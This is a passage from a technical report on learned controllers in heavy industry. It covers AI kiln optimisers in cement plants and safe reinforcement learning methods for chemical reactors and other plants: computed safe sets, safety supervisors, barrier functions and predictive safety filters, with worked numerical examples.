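The steadier clinker is indirect evidence of a steadier burning zone. A 33% fall in variance is an 18% fall in standard deviation, close to the 20% in the previous section's example, where the owner offset the benefit by running nearer the trip point. Something similar may be happening at Mokra. Jiří Matykan, an engineer there, says in ZKG that the software lets the plant "run closer to the bounds of our ID fan’s limit", though still on the safe side. This fan draws air and gas through the kiln. Near its limit, it can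 add little air if the fuel surges, so the controller has to cut the fuel instead.

### What takes over from a learned layer

In the layered design, the software collects process and laboratory data, sends them to a cloud service and returns new setpoints to the existing controller (Carbon Re brochure, 2024). According to World Cement (2026), engineers choose an objective, such as lower fuel cost, and can add constraints. The software then simulates the possible setpoints on a digital model of the process and recommends the one that best meets the objective.

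If the connection to the cloud fails, the conventional controller can keep working towards the last target it received, but that target can become out of date. An oxygen target of 2% that suited yesterday's steady fuel may be too low if today's fuel varies more, and the controller will keep holding the kiln at 2%. A timer could return the target to a cautious 3% whenever updates stop.

A wrong target is harder to deal with than a missing one. The conventional controller can reject targets outside fixed bounds, but it will follow a bad target within them. Operators who come to trust the software may widen those bounds, which allows larger savings but also larger mistakes. At the Turkish producer Çimsa's plant in Eskişehir, staff had found it hard to keep the old expert system switched on. With Carbon Re's software, they use the expert system more and the limits are wider, according to the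 company's article in ZKG.

If the conventional controller also fails, or operators switch it off, the basic loops hold their last setpoints and the operators steer the kiln. If they don't react in time, the trips act. If the learned software fails at Mokra, the plant therefore still has a predictive controller, the basic loops, the operators and the trips. All four were in place before the software was installed, and the plant's staff already knew how to use them.

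### Replacing the control stack

Carbon Re renamed itself Gigaton in May 2026 and raised $26 million the following month. Cambridge Enterprise's *Transforming industrial operations with autonomous AI control* describes Gigaton's platform as a replacement for the existing control stack, the layers of software between the measurements and the equipment. The platform forecasts the effect of each action before taking it. It adjusts the fuel mix, kiln speed and oxygen level by itself and continuously retrains on live data.

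"Control stack" could mean the predictive controller alone or the basic loops as well. If Gigaton replaces only the predictive controller, the basic loops hold their last setpoints after a failure, and an operator has to do the predictive controller's work by hand. If it replaces the basic loops too, nothing adjusts the fuel and air after a failure until an operator moves the equipment directly or a trip acts. The trips should remain in either case, because the safety standards require them to be separate from ordinary control. But they would have to act more often with fewer layers of control before them, and on a kiln each trip releases dust or forces a costly stop.

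Neither the announcement nor The Next Web's *Gigaton raises $26M to rip out the control software running heavy industry* specifies how much of the control stack Gigaton removes or what replaces it. Gigaton responds to worries about trust by saying that operators can see exactly why the software takes each action. This could help them spot a slow drift, but it would not help much with a fuel surge, which can raise carbon monoxide within seconds.

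The owner could keep the old controller on standby and switch to it when the new one performs badly, much as Winther and Fredriksen recommend. But the standby would be hard to keep fit for use. The company argues in its own ZKG article that conventional controllers need frequent specialist retuning as fuels change, and that the engineers who can do it often leave. A standby controller that nobody had tuned for two years might handle a new waste fuel badly just when the plant was relying on it. The plant would need to run it regularly, perhaps for a day each month.

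Replacement could improve performance, though it wouldn't provide a fallback. Two controllers with different models can work against each other. For example, the upper one may lower the oxygen target to save heat while the lower one raises the fuel feed to correct the temperature, and together these changes can cause an air shortage that neither would have caused alone. A single controller could plan both changes together and react faster than one that has to act by setting another controller's targets.

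Continuous retraining makes a controller's operating record weaker evidence, as a possible change of version did at Yokkaichi. If Gigaton's software changed every night, a trouble-free year would provide only one day's experience with each of 365 versions. Retraining can also make a controller worse at handling upsets, because a well-run kiln produces months of data in which the oxygen level hardly changes. Gigaton could reduce both problems by testing each version on a fixed set of recorded and simulated upsets before it takes control, and by keeping the last approved version ready.

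### Kilns under learned control in late 2026

Gigaton is expanding quickly. Global Cement's *Gigaton deploys AI kiln control at CIMPOR’s Portuguese plant* (2026) reported its latest installation in November, and Global Cement's *Gigaton lands AI contracts with JK Cement and Adani Cement* covers two Indian customers. Cambridge Enterprise also lists Heidelberg Materials, Holcim and the Irish company Mannok, and says Gigaton is still developing its next-generation platform with a small group of partners. Many of these plants may therefore be using the layered design.

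The company says that its software saves up to $1–3 million and 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at each plant. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently audited these figures. In an earlier article in ZKG, the company tied the 30,000 tonnes to a plant making two million tonnes a year. At the rate of 4.5 kg per tonne from the published trial at Mokra, such a plant would save at most 9,000 tonnes, less than a third of the claim. Later versions of the software may perform better, or some plants may have more to gain.

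Other suppliers sell similar products. In November, Optimitive agreed to offer its autonomous optimiser, OPTIBAT, in North America through a unit of the equipment maker thyssenkrupp Polysius. World Cement's *OPTIMITIVE & thyssenkrupp Polysius brings autonomous AI optimisation* (2026) promises higher output and lower emissions "without compromising quality or safety" but offers no evidence on safety. Global Cement's *ES Processing launches kiln optimiser at Sibline Cement* reports another installation. In Portugal, CIMPOR had already ordered a machine-learning optimiser from the kiln builder KHD for its Alhandra plant, according to World Cement's *Cimpor Portugal to install first Pyrorotor alternative fuel solution in Portugal*.

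Chinese producers are working on a larger scale. Xinhua's *China's cement sector goes digital, green amid nationwide AI drive* (2026) reports that Anhui Conch and Huawei have developed a model with more than 40 applications in use. One predicts the strength of clinker before laboratory results arrive, so operators can adjust the kiln sooner. Another adjusts the clinker-burning settings as conditions change, which saves coal. Jidong Cement has built a 10,000-tonne-a-day line at Tongchuan that Xinhua calls "zero-employee". If that means nobody is on site, staff elsewhere would have to respond to alarms, and someone would have to travel to the plant to clear a blocked cyclone or start a failed auxiliary drive.

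Some learned software could help prevent such events. Carbon Re has built a tool that checks pressure, temperature and gas readings for early signs of build-up. The company's article in ZKG describes a case in which the tool flagged anomalies before a ring of material formed inside a kiln. The article doesn't report how many rings the tool missed or how often it raised a false alarm, so its value as a warning system is still unclear.

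No supplier or cement maker appears to have published a safety argument for a learned kiln controller. Such an argument would document the ways the controller can fail and show what keeps the kiln within its limits in each case. Some of the evidence probably exists already. ABB's brochure for Expert Optimizer shows a monitoring screen that lists operator interventions and downtime, and ABB reports that Cemindo Gemilang keeps a logbook of why its optimiser stopped. Plants that burn waste in the EU must also measure carbon monoxide continuously. An owner could publish these records for a year before and a year after installing a learned controller, together with the bounds on the controller's targets and the results of switching it off without warning.

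## A simulated reactor: keeping the controller inside a computed safe set

Operating records can show how a learned controller has behaved so far, but to claim a plant will stay within its limits under every disturbance in a stated range, engineers need to know its safe set, the states from which some allowed action can keep it within those limits. If the plant is small enough, they can compute this set and block any action that would lead out of it. Researchers at the University of Alberta did this for the simulated 100-litre reactor described earlier, which drifts away from its 350 K operating point unless something keeps adjusting the coolant.

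### Finding the edge

The invented reactor from the first section shows what the computation has to find. Let x be its temperature in degrees above 150 °C. Each minute the reaction adds 0.1x degrees, cooling removes u, which is at most 2, and a disturbance w adds or subtracts up to 0.5:

x⁺ = 1.1x − u + w

The safe set ended at 165 °C, or x = 15. Lowering the operating limit by five degrees, to x = 20, would not move this edge, because the edge depends on the reaction, the cooling and the disturbances. The limit would move the edge only if it were set below x = 15.

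Here a line of algebra gives the edge. For most plants, a computer has to start with every state inside the operating limits X and keep removing those that the controller could not hold for one more step:

S₀ = X

Sₖ₊₁ = every x in Sₖ for which some u in U puts f(x, u, w) in Sₖ for every w in W

If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is control-invariant. It is also the largest such set, since the procedure removes only states from which the reactor would eventually break a limit.

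In the invented reactor, the first round removes everything above 19.55, because from there even full cooling may not keep x below 20 for the next minute. The second round lowers the edge to 19.13, and the 30th lowers it to 15.29. A reactor that starts at 15.29 can stay below 20 for 30 minutes against the worst disturbance, but not forever. Stopping the computation early therefore leaves a set that is slightly too large, and a controller that relied on it could enter a state from which even full cooling may eventually fail to keep x below 20.

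### Sorting the states into boxes

The Alberta method comes from *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (Decardi-Nelson and Liu, 2020). A computer divides the operating region into boxes and draws an arrow from one box to another if some allowed action can take the plant there in one step. A box with no outgoing arrows leads only out of the region, so the computer discards it, along with any box whose every path ends in such a box. It then halves the remaining boxes and repeats.

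Disturbances can also help the controller. A cold batch of feed might cool an overheating reactor, for example, but a safety guarantee must hold without such help. The method therefore draws a separate map for each disturbance and keeps only the boxes that remain safe on every map. This allows the controller to use a different action for each disturbance, which suits disturbances that the plant measures before the controller acts. If the controller has to act first, one action must work for all disturbances, as in the formula above.

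After any finite number of rounds, the set is still too large, and Decardi-Nelson and Liu warn that such sets are not very useful for control. They therefore add a small error to every predicted state and stop once the set has almost stopped shrinking. They prove that the resulting set is control-invariant. In their examples, however, the computer tried only ten points in each box, so those sets are correct only if the ten points represented the whole box.

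The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, a plant with two variables needs 10,000 boxes, one with three needs a million, and one with six needs a trillion. The Tennessee Eastman plant, which has 50 state variables, would need 10¹⁰⁰. Other methods have the same problem. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by solving a partial differential equation, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

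Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2022), in *An efficient implementation of graph-based invariant set algorithm*, made the box method about eight times faster on the Alberta reactor by splitting only the boxes near the edge of the set. Running it on parallel processors made it about three times faster. Even if the two gains combined to make it 24 times faster, that would not offset the hundredfold increase in boxes from adding one more variable.

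### Training with and without the set

The Alberta reactor has only two state variables, the temperature and the concentration of unreacted material, so its safe set is easy to compute and draw. The set covers the whole permitted temperature range, 345 to 355 K, but only part of the concentration range, which runs from 0 to 1 mole per litre. For example, a reactor at 350 K with 0.9 moles per litre is in the middle of its temperature range, but by the published equations it would pass 355 K in about four seconds, before the controller's next move, even with the coldest coolant.

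In *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, Bo, Agyeman, Yin and Liu used the set to train a neural network that chooses the coolant temperature every six seconds. Training consisted of 10,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, all starting inside the set. The reward was 10,000 for each step that ended inside the set and −1,000 for each step that ended outside. After a step outside, the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state so that the network could choose again. The researchers trained a comparison network the same way, with the operating limits in place of the safe set.

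The researchers then tested both kinds of network from the same 10,000 starting points, with nothing to correct their mistakes. On average over 20 repeats, the networks trained with the set left it in 8.42% of runs, compared with 34.30% for those trained without it. Even after 50,000 training runs, the networks trained without the set left it in 14.58% of runs, so using the set helped more than training five times as much. One likely reason is that the comparison networks spent part of their training in states from which no action could have saved the reactor. The study changed the starting points, rewards and resets together, so it cannot show which change helped most.

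Chance also had a large effect on the results. Across 20 repeats that differed only in their random choices, the best network failed in 0.02% of runs and the worst in 13.90%. Using the safe set made training more efficient, but it did not guarantee that the network itself would be safe.

### When the learned action would leave the set

The guarantee comes from a program that Bo and colleagues call the Safety Supervisor, which sits between the network and the reactor. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is inside the safe set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the supervisor penalises the network, retrains it immediately and has it propose another action. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the supervisor uses a safe action from a backup table.

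The proof starts from the definition of the set, which ensures that a reactor inside it always has at least one safe action. If the supervisor finds such an action and lets only safe actions through, the next state is also inside the set, and the same argument applies there. The theorem assumes that the network can keep retraining until it finds a safe action, but a real controller has only six seconds. With disturbances included, one check takes about 0.2 seconds and one round of retraining about two seconds, so the researchers calculate that two rounds fit. After that, the guarantee depends on the backup table, which must hold a safe action for every state in which retraining might fail. Engineers could fill the table while computing the set, since some of the algorithms that compute it also record the safe actions for each state.

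With the supervisor on, the reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 runs. The network's failure rate without the supervisor fell from 7.91% before these runs to 0.02% after them. Retraining during operation doesn't affect the safety argument here, although it would normally weaken the evidence from a controller's operating record, as it does for cement kilns. The argument would hold even if the network proposed actions at random, but many of the actions would then come from the table, and production would probably suffer.

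Bo and colleagues also tested feed disturbances of up to 0.1 moles per litre in concentration and 2 K in temperature. They computed a smaller safe set that allows for these disturbances and stored it as a polygon, so a state is inside if it is on the right side of every edge. For each proposed action, the supervisor searches for the disturbance that would push the reactor furthest past an edge, and rejects the action if any disturbance could push the reactor out of the set. This version also kept the reactor inside the set in all 10,000 runs. When the supervisor checked only the predicted state without disturbances, the reactor left the set in 28 runs.

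The polygon makes checking fast, but it can fit the safe set poorly. Decardi-Nelson and Liu point out that the safe set of a nonlinear plant can have any shape and may contain holes. A polygon drawn around a hole or a dent would include unsafe states.

Since the lower temperature limit serves as a rough floor on production, the result is that the simulated reactor keeps operating within bounds under the stated disturbances. The researchers calculated that the most productive steady state is at 354.98 K, only 0.02 degrees below the upper limit. Their best controller stayed well below that limit and produced about 15% less than the theoretical maximum. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a reactor running so close to the limit could not absorb a disturbance.

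The experiment confirms the logic of the method, but the supervisor used the same equations as the simulated reactor and received exact values for the temperature and concentration. A real supervisor would have neither advantage, and many plants measure concentrations late or only in the laboratory.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Instead of storing a set as boxes or edges, engineers can describe it with a function that gives one number for each state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and the controller has to make sure that

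V(x⁺) ≤ V(x)

If V never rises, a plant that starts in the set of states where V ≤ c cannot leave that set. If the set lies within the operating limits, the plant will never violate them.

Suppose the invented reactor has to stay near x = 10, where cooling by one degree a minute balances the reaction. Let V = (x − 10)². From x = 14, full cooling lowers the temperature to 13.9 even with the worst disturbance, and V falls from 16 to 15.2. From x = 16, under the same conditions, the temperature rises to 16.1 and V rises too. The function therefore works up to V = 25, or temperatures between x = 5 and x = 15. Very close to the target, a disturbance can still push V up slightly, so the temperature is guaranteed only to stay within about half a degree of the target.

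A Lyapunov function makes the plant move towards one target. That is more than safety requires, and it gets in the way if the most profitable operating point keeps changing. A control barrier function h asks for less. It is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use this condition for a controller that acts in steps:

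h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − η)h(x), where η is above 0 and at most 1

If h(x) is zero or more, the right side is too, so the next state is also inside the set. The plant may move freely, but it can use up at most a fraction η of its remaining margin in one step. The version for continuous time, which Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use for robots, is

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

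In this formula, f(x) + g(x)u is the rate at which the state changes, so the first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α grows with h and is zero when h is zero, so h is not allowed to decrease at the edge of the set.

A safety filter uses the inequality to correct the learned controller. At each step it looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the barrier:

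minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over u in U, subject to the barrier inequality

When the action enters the inequality linearly, this is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. For the invented reactor, let h = 15 − x and η = 0.2. At x = 14 the margin is 1 degree and may shrink to 0.8, so the next temperature must not exceed 14.2. Under the worst disturbance, this requires at least 1.7 degrees of cooling. If the learned controller outputs 1.2, the filter raises it to 1.7. At x = 10 the barrier requires only 0.5, so the filter leaves an output of 1.2 unchanged.

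The barrier h has to describe the safe set. If an engineer used the operating limit instead, with h = 20 − x, the filter would accept 1.3 degrees of cooling at x = 16, where the worst disturbance can already overpower full cooling. The filter would run out of permitted actions only above x = 18.3, more than three degrees too late. Finding an h for which an allowed action always exists is as hard as finding the safe set.

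Many filters avoid having no solution by allowing the inequality to be relaxed at a large penalty. Kushwaha and Biron do this too, and their proof covers only the steps where the filter did not relax the inequality. The filter also protects only the limits written as barriers. In their simulations of a balancing pole and two kinds of drone, the better of two learning algorithms never broke a protected limit when filtered, but did so in up to 58% of runs without a filter. On one drone task, however, the filtered controller broke other limits, such as those on speed and angle, in 12.6% of steps.

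Filtering can also interfere with learning. If the filter turns many different proposals into the same action, they all receive the same reward, so the algorithm can't tell which proposal was better. For this reason, the algorithm learned nothing in four of the ten balancing-pole runs. When Kushwaha and Biron subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each correction, it learned in all four.

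### A Lyapunov penalty for an unstable reactor

The word "Lyapunov" in the name of a method does not mean that the method proves anything. Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, trained four standard reinforcement learning algorithms on a reactor of the same general kind as Alberta's. The reward was the squared temperature error with a minus sign, so the best possible total was zero. Most of these algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The researchers treated −Q as a Lyapunov function and added two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

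λ₁ × max(0, Q) + λ₂ × max(0, Q_previous − Q)

The first penalty discourages positive values of Q, and the second discourages falls in Q, which would be rises in the supposed Lyapunov function.

Like the reward penalties described earlier, these penalties encourage safety but do not prove it. The second penalty also does not test a Lyapunov condition, which concerns how a function changes between successive states of the reactor. For three of the four algorithms, the penalty instead compares the network's current estimate with Q_previous, its estimate for the same recorded data one training update earlier. A network could therefore satisfy it perfectly while the reactor's temperature rose out of control. For the fourth algorithm, PPO, the printed formula has the opposite signs from the explanation in the text, which may be a misprint.

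The incentive still seems to have helped. Torraca Neto and colleagues tested each controller in 20 runs with increasing measurement noise and a setpoint change halfway through. With the penalties, the temperature overshot less after the change and the runs varied less. The researchers say they aimed for stability rather than staying within safety limits, and they don't report how many violations occurred. An engineer could use the method to get a better controller and then put a filter around it.

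### When the plant differs from the model

A computed safe set is correct only for the plant in the model. In the invented reactor, modest changes move its edge a long way:

| Change in the plant | Edge of the safe set (x) |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The reaction adds 0.12x a minute instead of 0.1x | 12.5 |
| Disturbances reach 0.8 degrees instead of 0.5 | 12 |
| Fouling cuts the maximum cooling from 2 degrees to 1.6 | 11 |
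| All three of these together | 6.7 |
| Only a one-minute delay, with no cooling already on its way | 13.2 |

If the cooling jacket fouled and nobody updated the supervisor, it would continue to allow states between 11 and 15, where the weakened cooling could no longer protect the reactor. Engineers can allow for expected changes by computing the safe set with the weaker cooling from the start, which reduces the operating range. If control actions take effect after a delay, the state has to include the actions still pending, which adds variables to a computation that can barely handle them.

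Kushwaha and Biron tested similar changes on their simulated drones. The motors of the larger model could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so making the drone 5% heavier used up half of that range. The filtered controller then broke the altitude limit in every run. Replacing the filter's learned model with the simulator's own equations for the original drone gave the same result, because a more accurate model could not make up for the missing thrust. A one-step delay did no harm to the drones but made the balancing pole unsafe with every method they tried.

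A filter that looks one step ahead can also miss dangers that take several steps to avoid. In one task, a simulated robot ran along a corridor and had to turn before it could push away from a wall. By the time the barrier inequality required a push, the robot was facing the wrong way. The filtered controller was unsafe in 26% of runs, compared with 16% for an unfiltered method that only limited the average number of violations.

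### Why a measured error margin can fail

When engineers have no trusted equations, they can fit a model to data and leave a margin for its errors. Kushwaha and Biron used a Koopman model, which describes the plant by a longer list of features z, chosen so that the next list is roughly a linear function of the present one and the action:

z⁺ ≈ Az + Bu

The filter then requires the predicted barrier value to exceed its usual minimum by a margin ρ. A common way to choose ρ is to measure the model's errors on data not used for fitting and take a value that covers 95% of them.

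The margin covered about 95% of the errors for the controller that had collected the data. For newly trained controllers on the larger drone's tracking task, it typically covered 31%, and in the worst drone case only 3%. Coverage tended to be worse the further a controller's actions were from those in the data.

The fault was in the data, because the original controller had added so little random variation to its actions that the drone's state almost entirely determined them. The fitting procedure therefore could not separate the effect of a motor from the effect of the state that had led the controller to use it. For one of the four motors, the model even had the sign wrong and predicted that more thrust would push the drone down.

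Records from a running plant have the same weakness. If a control loop always opens the cooling valve as the reactor warms, the records contain hardly any cases of a hot reactor with little cooling. A model fitted to them could predict the past well and still be badly wrong about the valve's effect. A learned controller that departed from the loop's usual behavior would then enter the region where both the model and its error margin were wrong.

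Measuring the errors again under the new controller restored the coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and the motors had too little range to satisfy them. Collecting new data with much larger random variations worked better, raising typical coverage on the drones to between 88% and 96%. In a plant, this would mean deliberately moving valves and accepting some poor product, which few operators would welcome near a safety limit.

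Kushwaha and Biron therefore recommend testing the finished combination of controller and filter. They freeze both, run 300 fresh simulations and accept the margin if at most eight are unsafe. The chance of approving a combination that is unsafe in more than 5% of runs is then at most 5%. This guarantee needs no assumption about the model inside the filter, but it is probabilistic and covers only the simulated conditions. Of 80 trained controllers, 68 passed with at least one margin. On a walking robot, the margins that passed were so large that the robot stayed safe largely by moving slowly, and its average score fell from 2,546 to 318. Engineers who choose a margin by safety tests alone may end up with a controller that stays safe by doing very little.

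The study replaces an earlier version by the same researchers. They audited and corrected the earlier version, repeated every experiment, and listed the claims they could no longer support.

### Learned certificates and larger systems

Some researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier function. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2023) fits such a network to plant data labelled safe or unsafe and combines it with a Lyapunov function. Its theory allows for the network's errors on new data, but the size of those errors is hard to estimate because a well-run plant produces few examples of unsafe operation.

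Another approach is to compress the state into a few numbers, which makes it practical to compute the safe set on a grid. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) does this with a learned compression and describes the resulting set as "approximately" invariant. It checks the set by simulating from randomly chosen starting points. If simulations from 10,000 such points all stayed inside, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the set's states lead out. But those states would probably lie close together near the edge, where a controller that seeks the most profitable operating point may keep the process much of the time.

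To avoid computing the large set, Yun and colleagues prove only that a simple controller can hold the system in a small region around a steady state. A second, learned controller, the backup, must steer the system into that region. At each step, a computer simulates the backup from the current state. The state is safe if the backup would bring the system into the small region in time without breaking a limit, and the filter permits only actions that keep such a return possible. Nobody has to prove that the backup works everywhere, because a poor one only makes the permitted region smaller.

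The method kept a simulated drone with ten state variables below a permitted ceiling in all 10,000 test runs, even though the vertical loop the drone had to follow rose above that ceiling. Its average position error was 0.59 metres with a learned backup and 1.34 metres with a conventional one. The learned backup did better because it could recover from more states near the ceiling. When the researchers removed the filter after training, no run was safe.

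The most computationally demanding part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of variables, so it would need about 125 times as much computation for the Tennessee Eastman plant's 50 variables as for ten. With the same increase in variables, a grid with 100 divisions per variable would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰. However, the proof assumes that the equations are known exactly and that there are no random disturbances, and neither is true of a chemical plant.

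In a plant, the choice of the small region would also affect the guarantee. If the region surrounds a productive steady state, the guarantee includes a way back to normal production, but if it consists of an empty, cold reactor, the guarantee is only that the plant can always shut down safely.

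## The predictive safety filter: checking for a way back before each action

Computing a plant's whole safe set is impractical beyond a few variables, so a predictive safety filter examines only the present state. Before each action, it searches for a sequence of later actions that would bring the plant to a region engineers already know is safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed the filter so that any learning algorithm or a person can propose the actions. They suggest using it to overrule a student driver, for example.

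### One search per action

The learned controller proposes an action u_L. The filter then looks for a plan of N actions, u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every xᵢ in X, every uᵢ in U, and x_N in R

Here x₀ is the plant's current state, X and U are the usual limits on states and actions, and R is the terminal region. Inside R, a simple controller that engineers have already checked can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. R might surround a stable operating point.

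If some successful plan begins with the proposed action, the filter lets that action through unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest action that does begin one. It stores the rest of the plan and searches again at the next step. If it then finds no full-length plan, it searches for one a step shorter, then two steps shorter, and so on. If N steps pass without a new full-length plan, the plant has reached R and the simple controller takes over.

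*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) describes a predictive safety filter as a special case of model predictive control. The filter has the same kind of model and limits, but its objective is to stay close to the action proposed by another controller.

### A tank with a slow outlet

Suppose a tank must not fill above 4 m. With the outlet shut, the level rises by 0.1 m per minute. The outlet takes five minutes to open, and the rate of rise falls steadily to zero as it opens. The average rise during those five minutes is 0.05 m per minute, so the level climbs another 0.25 m. The outlet must therefore start opening by the time the level reaches 3.75 m. If it starts opening at 3.75 m, the level at the end of each minute is 3.84, 3.91, 3.96, 3.99 and 4.00 m. The terminal region R contains every state in which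 the outlet is fully open and the level is at or below 4 m.

Suppose the learned controller always proposes keeping the outlet shut, and the filter checks its proposal once a minute. The filter needs a six-minute plan, with one minute for the proposed action and five to open the outlet. At 3.60 m, another minute with the outlet shut would raise the level to 3.70 m, and opening the outlet then would stop the rise at 3.95 m, so the filter allows the action. At 3.70 m, the same action would lead to a peak of 4.05 m, so the filter rejects it. The nearest action with a way back is to open the outlet by about 10% over the next minute, which is half the outlet's top speed.

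With decisions a minute apart, the filter has to intervene at any level above 3.65 m, because the level would pass 3.75 m before the next decision. A fixed trigger could work as well if the inflow never changed. But if the level were rising at only 0.05 m per minute, the outlet would balance the inflow when half open, and the filter would not have to intervene until about 3.94 m. The filter calculates this level from the present state, while a fixed trigger at 3.75 m would intervene far too early.

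### Why there is always a way back

Assume first that the model is exact and that the filter found a plan at the start. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The plant receives the first action of the plan and moves to the state that the model predicted, which is within the limits.
2. From this state, the remaining actions still form a valid plan. They pass through the same states as before and end in R, one step sooner.
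3. The filter therefore always has something to do. It either finds a new full-length plan, and the argument starts again, or it follows what is left of the old one.
4. If it never finds another full-length plan, the plant reaches R within N steps, and the simple controller keeps it within its limits from then on.

In the tank, one minute of opening raises the level from 3.75 m to 3.84 m, and the remaining four minutes of the plan still stop it at 4.00 m. As with the Safety Supervisor, the argument does not depend on any property of the learned controller.

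The filter needs a plan at the start. If someone switches it on when the level is 3.80 m and the outlet is shut, the tank will exceed its limit whatever the filter does.

The proof also depends on the terminal region. If an engineer left R out and only required the level to stay below 4 m for the next three minutes, the filter would accept another minute with the outlet shut at 3.74 m, because the level would reach exactly 4.00 m after two further minutes of opening. A minute later the level would be 3.84 m, and it would peak at 4.09 m even if the outlet opened at full speed. The region must also be as safe as the engineer believes. If the inflow grew until the level rose at 0.12 m per minute with the outlet shut, the level would still rise at 0.02 m per minute with the outlet fully open, and every plan would end with the tank slowly overfilling.

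### Leaving room for a wrong model

No plant follows its model exactly, so the second step of the proof needs repair. If the outlet sticks and takes six minutes to open, the level rises 0.30 m instead of 0.25 m, and a plan that starts at 3.75 m ends at 4.05 m.

The remedy is to tighten the limits, with more tightening for later steps of the plan. Suppose that the level can differ from the prediction by up to 1 cm each minute, and that the fully open outlet has enough spare capacity to hold the level against such errors. The filter then plans with a limit of 3.99 m after one minute, 3.98 m after two and 3.94 m after six. If the level is 1 cm too high after the first minute, every later level in the stored plan also rises by 1 cm. But each of those levels is now one minute closer, so its limit is 1 cm looser, and the plan still meets the limits. The tightening makes the filter intervene earlier,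 because it now accepts another minute with the outlet shut only up to 3.59 m, instead of 3.65 m.

In the tank, errors add up because nothing corrects them along the way. Many plants can correct part of each error, so the margins need not keep growing. Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the limits for step i by a fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 + √ρ + … + √ρ^(i−1))

where ε is the margin for one step and √ρ, a number below one, is the share of a deviation that remains after one step of good correction. If half of it remains and the first margin is 1 cm, the later margins are 1.5 cm, 1.75 cm and so on, and never exceed 2 cm. The theorem says that for any ε there is a size of model error small enough for the stored plan, with corrections, to remain valid. If the errors stay below that size throughout a run with a stated probability, the plant stays within its limits throughout the run with at least the same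 probability.

The engineer has to establish that error bound, and it may hold only where there are enough data. The filter can therefore also require the whole plan to stay in states and actions where the model is reliable. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this by training several neural networks to predict the same system and permitting plans only where the networks closely agree. Their proof assumes that the average prediction is unbiased where the networks agree and that a safe controller is available from the start. In tests on standard simulated tasks, a simplified version was much safer during training than earlier filters based on neural networks. However, networks trained on the same plant records could agree closely and still all share the same error.

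In their small original experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without going more than five degrees past the top. It succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, and never broke the limit, while the same learning method without the filter did. They chose the margins by simulation, and these made the terminal region at the end of a 20-step plan 38% smaller than it would have been without them. In that region the pendulum hung almost still with its motor off, so the proof covered a safe return to rest but not whether the learner would manage to swing the pendulum up.

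A small departure from the assumptions can leave the filter without any plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second search, whose plans may exceed the limits at a penalty. This search always has a solution, and it steers the plant back towards states from which the original filter can find a plan. The plant may be outside its limits in the meantime, so it still needs a trip.

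### Learning the filter itself

Building the search from a model takes work, and Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn it instead. For a plant with linear equations, the filter's search is a quadratic program, in which the computer chooses a plan y that minimises

½yᵀPy + qᵀy, subject to Hy + b ≥ 0

The proposed action determines q. Engineers normally calculate H and b from the model and the limits, but Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find them, with a reward that penalised violations and changes to the proposed action. To save time, the trained filter stops the solver after about ten iterations instead of waiting for it to converge.

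The researchers tested the learned filter on three simulated systems: a simple mass pushed back and forth, a pole balanced on a cart, and four connected water tanks. The tanks are a standard laboratory process and the closest of the three to an industrial plant. A conventional controller with added noise proposed the actions, and the researchers ran each test 100 times. They compared the learned filter with no filter, with a model-based predictive filter, and with an ordinary neural network trained to do the same job.

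| Tank test | Violations without a filter (share of steps) | Correction by the model-based filter | Correction by the learned filter | Correction by the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | 41% | 4.0 | 15.5 | 38.4 |
| Strong noise | 49% | 9.3 | 25.3 | 54.9 |
| Pumps fully on, then off | 94% | 62.0 | 60.7 | 55.6 |

The corrections are total squared changes to the proposed actions, so lower numbers mean less interference. All three filters prevented every violation on the tanks. With noisy proposals, the learned filter interfered about three to four times as much as the model-based one by this measure. But it was clearly faster, needing about 21,500 arithmetic operations per step instead of 2.6 million.

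The learned filter did better on the other systems. On the balancing pole, where the model-based filter used simplified equations, one tracking test gave violations in 68% of steps with that filter, 23% with no filter and none with the learned filter. This result is a reason to be wary of poor models, but the model-based filter also failed to find a plan on the simple mass, where its equations were exact. The noise was only in the proposed actions, so by the proof above a plan should always have remained available. The model-based filter probably lacked a proper terminal region or a stored backup plan.

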